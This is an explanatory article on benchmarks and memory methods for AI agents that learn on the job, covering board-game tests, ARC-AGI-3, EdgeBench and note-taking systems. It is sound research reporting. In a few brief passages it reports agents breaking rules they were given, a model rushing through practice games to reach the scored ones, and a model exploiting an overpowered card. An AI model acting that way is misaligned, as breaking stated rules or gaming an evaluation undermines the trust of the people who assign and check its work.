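The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests more recent models on longer professional assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders" of five assignments each, covering 89 roles in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. The assignments in a ladder belong to the same job, and later ones depend partly on facts, files or methods from earlier ones.

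One ladder puts the agent on a team whose computer chip uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the chip. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the patched version for security, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. To advance, it must meet every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness can keep notes and reusable procedures throughout the exam.

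The developers ran 17 combinations of model and harness under two sets of rules. In one run, the agent could submit each assignment once. In the other, an agent that failed was told which category of the checklist it had failed on and could submit again. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 42.17% of the levels with one submission and 47.67% with feedback and another submission. It finished 28 of the 120 ladders. Across the 17 combinations, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

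The 47.67% pass rate understates Claude Opus 5's performance, because an agent that fails a level can't attempt the rest of the ladder, and every level it doesn't reach counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 levels it reached, or 76%. That figure overstates its performance, because it got furthest on the ladders that suited it. Still, an employer would be wrong to conclude from the 47.67% that the best agent fails more than half of the assignments it attempts.

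The 5.3 points are not a gain in Asawa's sense either. An agent that gets two tries at an assignment will pass more often even if it forgets everything afterwards. The feedback also helps with that assignment, but on-the-job learning means doing better on the next one. The developers acknowledge that the comparison measures feedback and revision together. They say that measuring what the agents retained would require rerunning the exam with each agent's stored knowledge reset before every ladder and everything else unchanged.

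The pass rates don't show whether agents learn as they move up a ladder. With feedback, the median system passed the second assignment in 55% of the ladders where it had passed the first, and the fifth in 80% of those where it had passed the fourth, even though the checklists at the fifth level are about twice as long as those at the first. The higher rate could reflect learning, or it could arise because only the ladders an agent is good at are left by the fifth level. The developers warn that both effects are present.

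The exam could help to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the files, because testers can start an agent at any level and give it the files it would have produced by then. They could compare an agent that had worked through the first three levels of the chip ladder with one that started at the fourth with the finished list of fixes and the patches. If the two did equally well at the fourth level, the files would be enough to explain the first agent's performance, and a company could get the same result by passing them on. If the agent that had done the earlier levels did better, its experience would have added something that the files didn't contain.

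Changing the harness made a larger difference than feedback did. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two general-purpose harnesses, with the same tasks and rules. With feedback, they completed 28.2% of the levels on average in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. *SCLATE* (2026), which compares ten models in Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, found that models also differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory.

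Newer models weren't consistently better at the exam. With feedback, Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 23.5% of the levels, Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30.7%. The exam doesn't separate learning from general ability, so the drop from 3.7 to 3.8 doesn't show that 3.8 was worse at learning.

### Two days as an intern

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trainee-Bench, which makes the agent an intern at a simulated company. The agent has two to six tasks to juggle, such as auditing transactions, attending a meeting on time and planning an advertising campaign. The instructions leave out things it needs, such as a password or a manual, which it has to find in the company's files or get from simulated colleagues.

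Fu and colleagues tested learning by giving agents two days of work. The second day had the same kinds of task in the same order, but with different details. After the first day, the agents received feedback on the steps they had missed and used a memory system called MUSE to write lessons for themselves.

| Model and tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all tasks | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, easy tasks | 0.61 | 0.50 |
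| GPT-4o, hard tasks | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all tasks | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, easy tasks | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard tasks | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Both models did slightly worse overall on the second day. Fu and colleagues found that the agents wrote lessons about the particular steps they had missed, then often failed at different steps the next day. On easy tasks, the agents had few mistakes to learn from, and the few lessons they wrote could mislead them. A human intern can make the same error, for instance by checking every invoice for yesterday's mistake and missing a new one.

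The experiment compares two different days, so it doesn't measure gain properly. The details on the second day may have been harder, and with 50 scenarios a fall of 0.06 could be partly chance. A second day without the lessons would be a better control. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so the table is better evidence of how lessons can go wrong than of how often they do now.

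Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o hints on some of the hard tasks. People who knew the tasks wrote the hints in stages, and each stage made the planning easier. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas several rounds of learning from its own experience had added only 0.04. GPT-4o could evidently do most of the work once somebody had explained how to approach it.

The agent could have found the missing information, so its failure to explore was a capability deficit, like a failure to ask. An employer might still conclude that it only needed better instructions, since a helpful colleague could work around the deficit with a hint. How useful such hints are to a company depends on how often each one applies. Somebody can write a hint about auditing transactions once and reuse it every month, but if each new task needs its own hint, the person writing them has to work out much of each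 task for the agent.

### Simulated employers and real jobs

All of these tests are short compared with a job. The series in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 tasks, while an employee may do thousands in six months. *MetaClaw* (2026) describes a test of 44 simulated workdays in which the company's rules change through user feedback, but each of the first 30 days has only 10 to 15 questions. It isn't clear whether longer tests would make agents look better or worse. Agents would have more to learn from, but also more old notes to confuse them and more history than a context window can hold. Asawa plans longer series partly to find out whether keeping the whole history still works over hundreds or thousands of tasks. The results from Continual Learning Bench also don't yet include any system that updates its weights, and such a system might do better over a longer series.

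The designers also decide how much each task can teach about the next, and in AgentCL (Shu and colleagues, 2026) they do so deliberately. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it uses controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test memory and the ability to combine what an agent learned from different tasks. This is a sensible way to find out whether an agent can learn at all, but it doesn't show how much there is to learn in an ordinary job, where some tasks repeat almost exactly and others are unrelated to earlier ones. Most of these tests also give feedback more regularly than a real job does. The sales agent receives a score after every forecast, whereas a real analyst might wait a year to find out how many beds the New York shop sold, and by then the shop may have changed its prices.

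Hardly anyone has measured how people do on the same series of tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped build Continual Learning Bench, is working on human baselines for some of the benchmark's tasks. Until they exist, we can't tell how the best system's gain of 25.4% compares with a person's. It doesn't mean the system learned a quarter of what a person would have, because nobody could reach 100%. A perfect score on the database requires answering every question correctly without running a query, even the first question, when the agent has never seen the data. A perfect score on the bug fixes requires solving each one in a single step, and on the radio transmitters it requires reporting some channels before they have ever been active. The best system's gain would be more than half of a skilled person's if that person gained 40%, but only about a third if they gained 80%.

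The tests also leave out most of what a well-organised company would provide. In the invented example of the wholesaler, feedback added 20 points when the company had nothing written down and only 2 when it had already supplied the documents. The database series tests the first situation. Asawa and colleagues withhold any description of the tables so that the agent has something to discover, but many companies keep one and could give it to the agent on the first day. A stateless agent would then score higher on every question, and experience would add less. The gains therefore show how well an agent makes up for missing documentation, a skill that is useful to employers who have none.

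Another stateless run could include a page explaining which prices are in cents and which columns to stop using after the migration. The result would show how much of the difference is an integration problem. If the experienced agent still did better, it would have learned something the page left out, such as which queries tend to go wrong.

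## Tests of improvement through practice at games and long tasks

Testers can have an agent play a board game from the beginning as often as they like and ask people to do the same. This provides the human comparison that tests on series of work tasks mostly lack. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, had leading models practise one such game and found that they didn't improve, though by October newer models did improve with practice.

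### A board game in place of a job

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests models on *Earthborne Rangers*, in which a player builds a deck of cards and uses it to explore a wilderness, get past animals and obstacles, and complete missions. Epoch chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models probably didn't learn to play it in training, as they might have learned chess. It also consists mostly of text on cards, so poor vision isn't much of a handicap. An experienced player needs two to four hours for the five in-game days that the test covers, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

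Like a new employee, the agent starts the game with general ability, a manual and little idea of what works. The game also helps separate a model's failings from its employer's, because the agent doesn't need files it can't open or knowledge that only colleagues have. It gets the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, and it can discover which 21 objectives count towards its score by playing. If it fails to improve, the fault must lie in the model or the harness.

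The game is only partly comparable to a job, because its rules never change, nobody's taste affects the score, and an agent that starts badly can begin again, unlike a wholesaler who has had a bad month. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the group's own work. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although by then the best models were beating the median human at the board game.

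### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

In the July version of the test, called EBR-bench, each agent played the game 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of its playthroughs counted toward its score. Epoch AI told the agents this and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. But the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player had achieved. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through its last four practice games to get to the scored ones.

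The agents' main weakness was tactical. When animals and obstacles wear a player down, the player loses cards from the top of the deck, which is known as fatigue, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert keeps fatigue to about 0.6 cards per round by dealing with threats before pursuing objectives. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round, and a player making random moves loses 3.5. The deck has 24 cards, and Epoch AI's estimates of how long a day lasts fit the formula

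rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

which is what one would expect if the player also uses up one card each round. This gives the expert 15 rounds per day, the two models 7.7 and the random player 5.3. The models therefore had about half as much time as the expert to achieve anything, and they went on making the same mistake for 30 playthroughs.

The models also experimented very little. The strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, and there are 32 basic types of deck (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles), so a sensible player with 24 practice games would try many of them. But every model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and at least one model never tried another. Two older models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1, tried four to five times as many decks as Claude Opus 4.8. Better memory wouldn't solve this, because a model has no results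 to remember for decks it hasn't tried.

How a model chooses to practice seems to matter in other games too. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave models an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it ran against the seven strongest opponents. This is only a correlation, and more capable models may tend to choose harder opponents.

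Epoch AI tested whether the agents merely lacked the right lessons by giving them all the advice an experienced player could think of. The agents achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, depending on the model, but still fell well short of the expert, which suggests a capability deficit. Epoch AI later wrote a more specific guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, which raised scores by more. The amount of the shortfall that appears to come from missing information therefore depends on how closely the information spells out what the agent should do next.

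GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they were better from the start. Charts of AI progress usually don't separate starting skill from learning. For example, *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that models could barely beat *Slay the Spire* a few months earlier, while the best now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Results like these would be possible even if no model had learned anything from the games it played.

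### Human players and an outside audit

Epoch AI's July figures for expert play came from one person. For a better comparison, the group recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Two dropped out early, leaving 13. They played through a text interface with nearly the same information as the agents, and earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Anyone who achieved at least 10 objectives earned a bonus for being "better than AI". The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

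Epoch AI also began to measure learning separately from skill, much as Asawa and colleagues do with gain. It gave each model some runs of ten playthroughs and others of only two, and told the model in the short runs to score as high as possible immediately. Then

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two with no practice

The measure may slightly understate learning, because even an agent in a short run can use what it learned in the first playthrough to do better in the second.

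Epoch AI couldn't erase human players' memories, so it compared their final two playthroughs with their first two. The players knew that the early games didn't count, which could have exaggerated their improvement, but the transcripts show that they tried in earnest from the start. The benchmark's page charts the average and top human scores but not the human learning scores, so it doesn't show whether people learned more from ten playthroughs than the models did.

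Meanwhile, Epoch AI had hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the July version. The auditors found no particular flaws in it as a game, but thought that as a test of continual learning it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the models might have learned more with a better set-up. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, so the auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. They also suggested warning agents before compaction and scheduling it between games.

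Epoch AI declined these suggestions because it considered organising notes and coping with compaction to be abilities worth measuring. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare models. But an employer could easily require the agent to tidy its notes every Friday. If agents improved under such a rule, their failure to improve without it would be an integration problem. The July result therefore showed that the models didn't learn when given little help, but it was weaker evidence that they were unable to learn.

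Epoch AI's own experiments partly supported the auditors' complaint. In August it compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction close to the limit of the context window. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier compaction, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences amount to 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about as many as the first strategy guide added.

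### The banned card and the October results

GPT-6 Astra then did far better than any earlier model. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the benchmark's researchers, the model got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it, while the best human player had also exploited it.

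On 22 September Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". Several other leading models did about as well without it. The ban makes sense for a learning test, since a model that knows the trick has little left to practise. Most employers, however, would value a new employee who found a legitimate way to skip half the work. A perfect score also doesn't show whether Astra discovered the trick by playing or worked it out from the card's text, which would be reasoning rather than learning from experience.

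The learning scores are better evidence. At the time of the audit, they were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, a gain of nearly a quarter of the maximum. Other frontier models achieved two to three more. Epoch AI ran several settings, usually with only five runs each, so the highest figure probably overstates Opus 5.5's improvement somewhat. Still, several models now had positive learning scores, and Epoch AI observed that the more capable ones also took better notes.

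### One model in two harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness. The benchmark is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the controls and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, found that people could solve every game. R&D World reported that every frontier model ARC Prize tested at launch scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's results in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

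| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. During a game, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, so Astra has its earlier conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. The adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

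Astra scored higher with more reasoning in the standard harness, but even at maximum effort it scored 34 points lower than with the adapter and no extra reasoning. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The weights were identical, so the lower scores reflect an integration problem. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and it will report both scores.

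ARC Prize also counts the actions a player takes, to measure how much experience the player needed to work out a game. On 96% of levels in the maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it used 51.7% fewer per level. The people were members of the public, not experienced puzzle-solvers, but the result still contradicts the idea that a language model always needs more experience than a person to learn something new.

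In another harness, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra learned from experience in a fairly ordinary sense, though what it learned is stored in a few files and not in its weights.

A harness that helps with one game may not help with the next. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* reports on a study that used language models to improve harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The changes raised scores on the games used during development. On new games the average gain was 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4), so there may have been no benefit. Similarly, an employer with a good harness for the accounts department may have to develop another for sales.

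### Twelve hours on one task

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, studied improvement on more open-ended work. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents can work on each task for at least 12 hours, and human experts' recorded effort averaged 57 hours per task. As it works, an agent can run its own tests and submit versions to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments.

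Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed what the researchers call a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢd/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling the score approaches, tₘᵢd is the time it takes to reach half of that ceiling, and β is how sharply the score improves around that point. The score rises quickly at first and then levels off. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. It gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours.

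Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by assuming that solving part of a task makes other parts easier. If x is the share of the attainable score that an agent has reached, progress then depends both on how much it has solved and on how much remains:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Time is on a logarithmic scale because each further step is supposed to require a search several times larger. Solving this equation gives the curve above. But other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the good fit isn't strong evidence for this explanation. The smoothness comes from averaging, since on individual tasks agents often made no progress for hours and then suddenly improved.

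A rising curve doesn't prove that the agents learned, since the best score so far can never fall and more attempts mean more chances to get lucky. To check this, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts, so luck alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the agent in the continuous run also kept its unfinished work, so some of the 6.9-point difference may be because some tasks take more than two hours, even for an agent that learns nothing.

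### What doubled every three months

Zhu and colleagues also report that agents' "learning speed" has doubled about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points out of 100, and measured how many points each model gained in two hours. The gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which would imply a doubling about every two and a half months. The three-month figure comes from a line fitted to the two best models at each release date.

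The similar first attempts are meant to rule out that newer models simply knew more at the start, but they don't do so completely. If two programmers each hand in a first version that crashes immediately, both score nothing. Two hours later the better programmer will probably have the better program, without necessarily having learned more from the crash. A model that generates text faster also gets more done in two hours. However, a larger share of later models' submissions beat their previous best, so they didn't improve just by submitting more often. This suggests that they were making better use of the feedback.

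"Learning speed" here means improvement on one task within two hours. It doesn't measure how many examples an agent needs, how long the agent remembers a lesson, or whether practice on one task helps with the next. The trend also can't continue for long on these 18 tasks, because a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

### From one run to six months

These results are evidence against the claim that language models are permanently unable to improve with practice. That claim fitted EBR-bench well in July, but by October several models had positive learning scores, even though their weights still didn't change while they played. This is roughly what Lambert expected when he said that larger systems would produce something indistinguishable from continual learning. It also suggests that anyone relying on a six-month-old trial to judge how well an agent learns should repeat the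 trial.

Patel's video editor, however, needs to keep improving for six months, or about 1,000 working hours. Ten playthroughs of the board game would take a person only 20 to 40 hours, and the longest EdgeBench runs lasted 72 hours. It isn't clear that more practice would help. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs, but the extra games made little difference, and it dropped them in September to save money. The newest models might benefit more. A flattening curve isn't itself a sign of a deficit, since people's improvement slows down too, as Weiss found among production workers. Employers care about how good the agent is when it stops improving.

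None of these tests checks whether what an agent learns in one run helps it in a different job, or whether it still works after the rules change. Like the tests on series of related tasks, they also give more feedback than a real job, where a finance director would not comment on hundreds of drafts of a sales report. In one EdgeBench task, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The others still helped it work out which part of the analysis was wrong, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

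## Notes, memory stores and long context

The agents that had improved at the board game by October still had fixed weights, so anything they carried over from one playthrough to the next was text. If text can also carry six months of experience in an office, a company needs a good way to store what its agents find out and put it back in the context window, not a new kind of model. Developers have tried at least six ways to do this.

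| Method | What the harness stores | Who decides what to keep | How it returns to the context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message and result | Nobody, since it keeps everything | All of it, with every request |
| Compaction | A summary of the session | The model, when the window is filling up | The summary replaces the session |
| Notebook | A file of notes | The model, as it works | The harness loads the file or the model opens it |
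| Extraction and retrieval, as in Mem0 | Many short, separate memories | A model that reads the conversation | A search fetches the memories closest in meaning to the request |
| Playbook, as in ACE | A list of lessons, each with a record of how often it helped | A model that reviews finished attempts | The agent reads the list before each task |
| Skills and instruction files | Written procedures and rules, sometimes with programs | Usually a person | Instructions load at the start, and a skill loads when a task needs it |

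### The full history

Keeping the whole history in the context window avoids having to guess what will matter, but accuracy falls as the window fills. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported losses between 13.9% and 85%, and says that many harnesses therefore shorten the history well before the window is full.

A model given a history of events also has to work out the lessons itself. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps such as email. Filling DeepSeek-V3.1's context window with worked examples raised its average score only from 42.4% to 46.0%, while a written list of lessons from the training tasks raised it to 59.4%. The model's reasoning mode was off, and a model that reasons for longer might get more out of the raw examples.

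### What a summary leaves out

Compaction loses whatever the summary omits, and *KVMem* (2026) points out that the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what later steps will need. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a typical attempt to reduce this risk, pauses the task and has the model write a handoff note for another agent, with the progress so far, key decisions, constraints and next steps.

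Asking for the constraints doesn't guarantee that the model will include them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so nothing restores a rule once it has gone. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. (Some agents did break the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so forgetting wasn't the cause.)

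The two models with million-token windows scored about the same however often the harness compacted the history. An agent can check its progress by reopening the files it has written, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Much of what a new employee learns from being corrected is of the last two kinds, such as not changing the price list without asking. A benchmark that scores only the finished product won't detect this loss.

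Storing more doesn't necessarily help. When the harness saved the complete history to a file and included the file's location in the summary, no model did better. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Notebooks and memory stores

A model that is allowed to rewrite its own notes can ruin them. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had 18,282 tokens of notes after 60 steps and was 66.7% accurate. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. This is a single case, but it could happen in any system that lets the model replace all its notes at once.

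Notes can also preserve mistakes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that sometimes save a user's false claims. In one harness, agents failed 36.3% of follow-up tasks on the same subject. The failure rate fell only to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, but to 30.3% when the user had the agent edit the stored note.

Mem0 and similar systems store each memory separately, so they don't have to rewrite a whole file. A model reads the conversation and extracts short statements, such as "the director doesn't want recalled goods subtracted from sales". It compares each statement with the most similar stored memories, then adds it, merges it with an old one or deletes an old one that it contradicts. When a new request arrives, a search fetches the memories closest to it in meaning. The search can miss a relevant memory that doesn't resemble the request.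 For example, "please do the March report" might not retrieve the memory about recalled goods. Tablan and colleagues point out that researchers mostly test whether such stores can recall a fact, which is easier than using it to do better work.

### A playbook that grows

Zhang and colleagues designed Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, to prevent the kind of collapse they had seen in the notebook. It uses the same model in three roles. The first attempts a task, the second reviews the attempt and draws lessons, and the third turns the lessons into short entries. Each entry has a number and a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. Ordinary software then adds the new entries and removes duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole list.

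The 59.4% on AppWorld came from a playbook whose reviewer had the correct answers to the training tasks. Without those answers, the agent scored 57.2%, though it could still see whether its code ran. The test tasks differed from the training tasks but used the same apps, so the lessons carried over to new work within those apps.

The results were less consistent in finance. On one test, an agent had to label figures in company filings with one of 139 categories. Its score rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when it updated its playbook as it went and was given the right answer after each item. Without the answers, updating the playbook lowered its score to 67.3%, because the agent had no reliable way to tell a good lesson from a bad one. On a second test, which involved calculations, the agent improved from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the answers. If nobody comments on an agent's reports, its updates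 could be making it better or worse, and the company wouldn't easily find out which.

ACE also did much worse than keeping the full history on Continual Learning Bench, so a playbook isn't always better. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has an agent revise the note-taking procedure itself, and reports higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many practice attempts.

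### Learning from verdicts and corrections

Tablan and colleagues tested whether the feedback a business already produces is enough for an agent to learn from. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks of the bank benchmark four times, finishing each round before starting the next, and a simulated customer behaved a little differently each time. The baseline agent could search the bank's policy documents but kept nothing between attempts, so any improvement over it came on top of what the documents provided.

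One group of agents was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. Another group was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure, as an employee might be when an expert reviews their work. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule in the form "when this situation arises, do this". For agents given the correct actions, software rejected any rule that left out a decisive detail, such as a product name. An agent told only that it had failed could record what to avoid, but not what to do instead.

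| Model | Feedback | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict only | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and correction | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and correction | 26 | 48 | 62 |

Averaged over the four rounds, verdicts raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections raised Sonnet 5's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline. These averages include the first round, when memory held little or nothing useful. In the fourth round, corrections tripled Mistral Large's successes and doubled Sonnet 5's.

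Corrections helped more than verdicts alone because they contained the answer. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory. With verdicts alone, it had to find solutions by trial and error and solved five. However, after solving a task, the agent that received only verdicts solved it again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections.

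The agents repeated the same tasks, so this is a weaker test of learning than it first appears. By the end of the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet success in that round was about the same as without memory. Lessons helped when the same situation came back but did little in other situations. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule. The experiment doesn't show whether the wholesaler's agent, having learned about recalled kettles, would know what to do with a toaster.

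The feedback was also always correct and immediate. Sonnet 5 received the correct actions after every failure, but it still failed 49 of the 97 tasks in the fourth round. In most of those failures, the agent either didn't find its own rule or had the rule and didn't carry it out properly, so missing information can't explain them.

The rules also helped other models. With Sonnet 5's finished store, Mistral Large averaged 28.9%, compared with 23.7% in the fourth round with its own notes. Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with the notes of the much weaker Mistral Large. This matters because a company will probably replace its model within a year, and it can keep the notes when it does.

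### Rules that software checks

A model can have a rule in its context window and still break it. *TellOnce* (2026) measured how often coding agents followed a user's preferences. The agents followed 31.6% of the relevant preferences with no stored rules, 42.5% with the memory store Mem0, and 55.0% with the complete list of rules. Giving them only the rules that applied to the task made little difference (54.0%), so the length of the list wasn't the main problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then ignored it in the work. Turning the rules into automatic checks raised compliance to 70.1%.

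*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system that takes the same idea further. For example, an agent might reject an invoice because it has no work order, when an accountant knows that this supplier never needs one. The accountant explains this in ordinary language, and a model drafts a rule with exact conditions, such as the supplier's name and the reason for the rejection. Software checks that the rule applies to that invoice, then runs it on a sample of other cases to see whether it matches any that it shouldn't. If it does, the model narrows the conditions and tries again, up to three times. The rule takes effect only after the accountant approves it, and the system records who did so and when.

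From then on, ordinary software decides whether the rule applies, so the decision is the same every time. When it does apply, the software either changes a field to a known value or has a model correct part of the output. If the agent stopped too early, a model finishes the job. The agent never learns about the supplier, so it can keep rejecting the same invoices indefinitely while the system fixes them. An employer may not mind, since the invoices come out right, but the method depends on conditions that software can test, so it suits invoices better than essays.

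People can switch a rule off without deleting it, and can restore earlier versions of the rule base. Omran and colleagues also want to move frequently used rules into the agent itself and flag rules that haven't applied in a long time, but neither is automatic yet. They built a working version for invoices but report no accuracy figures, so it isn't known how much such rules improve an agent's work.

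### Twenty corrections and five rules

The editor of a magazine for bicycle shops who has an agent draft short news items might make twenty corrections in a month. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) includes a prompt for turning such corrections into rules. The model compares its own text with the user's revision and lists the preferences it infers from what the user changed or left alone, which for this editor might come to five rules.

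| Corrections | Rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Start with the news, not the background | Regular readers already know the background to most stories |
| 4 | Cut quotations in which a company praises itself | The editor would keep one that accidentally admitted a delay |
| 3 | Give prices without sales tax | The readers are shopkeepers, who can reclaim it |
| 3 | Don't end with a prediction | A prediction by a named expert is fine |
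| 2 | Write "e-bike", not "electric bicycle" | Nothing |
| 2 | None | The editor cut one joke and added another |

The rules cover 18 of the 20 corrections, and an agent that followed them would save the editor a lot of work the next month. But they can fail in slightly different cases. When the agent drafts an item about a new import tariff, it leaves the background until last, and the readers, who don't know the background this time, can't follow the story. Adding the reason to the rule would have helped, but the editor had deleted six opening paragraphs without giving one.

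The company can give the agent both the rules and the corrections behind them. Twenty items of 300 words, before and after editing, come to about 12,000 words, which is a small part of a million-token window. After reading them, the agent might notice that the background always concerned something familiar. Like a new assistant, it probably still couldn't work out the editor's sense of humour from two jokes.

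Suppose the magazine opens a website for the general public, who do pay sales tax. The third rule makes every price on the website misleading. The editor fixes one price and tells the agent why, but if the agent applies the correction only to the current conversation and nobody changes the file, the next session will start with the old rule. A search for unused rules wouldn't find this one, because it applies to almost every item. If the rule had included its reason, "because our readers are shopkeepers", an agent that knew about the website might have noticed the problem.

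Some preferences change without warning. In one scenario from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a user has let an assistant handle several errands in one reply. A cheap flight goes unbooked as a result, and from then on the user wants one item at a time, so the old note about the user's preference, which had been correct, is now outdated.

### What current products remember

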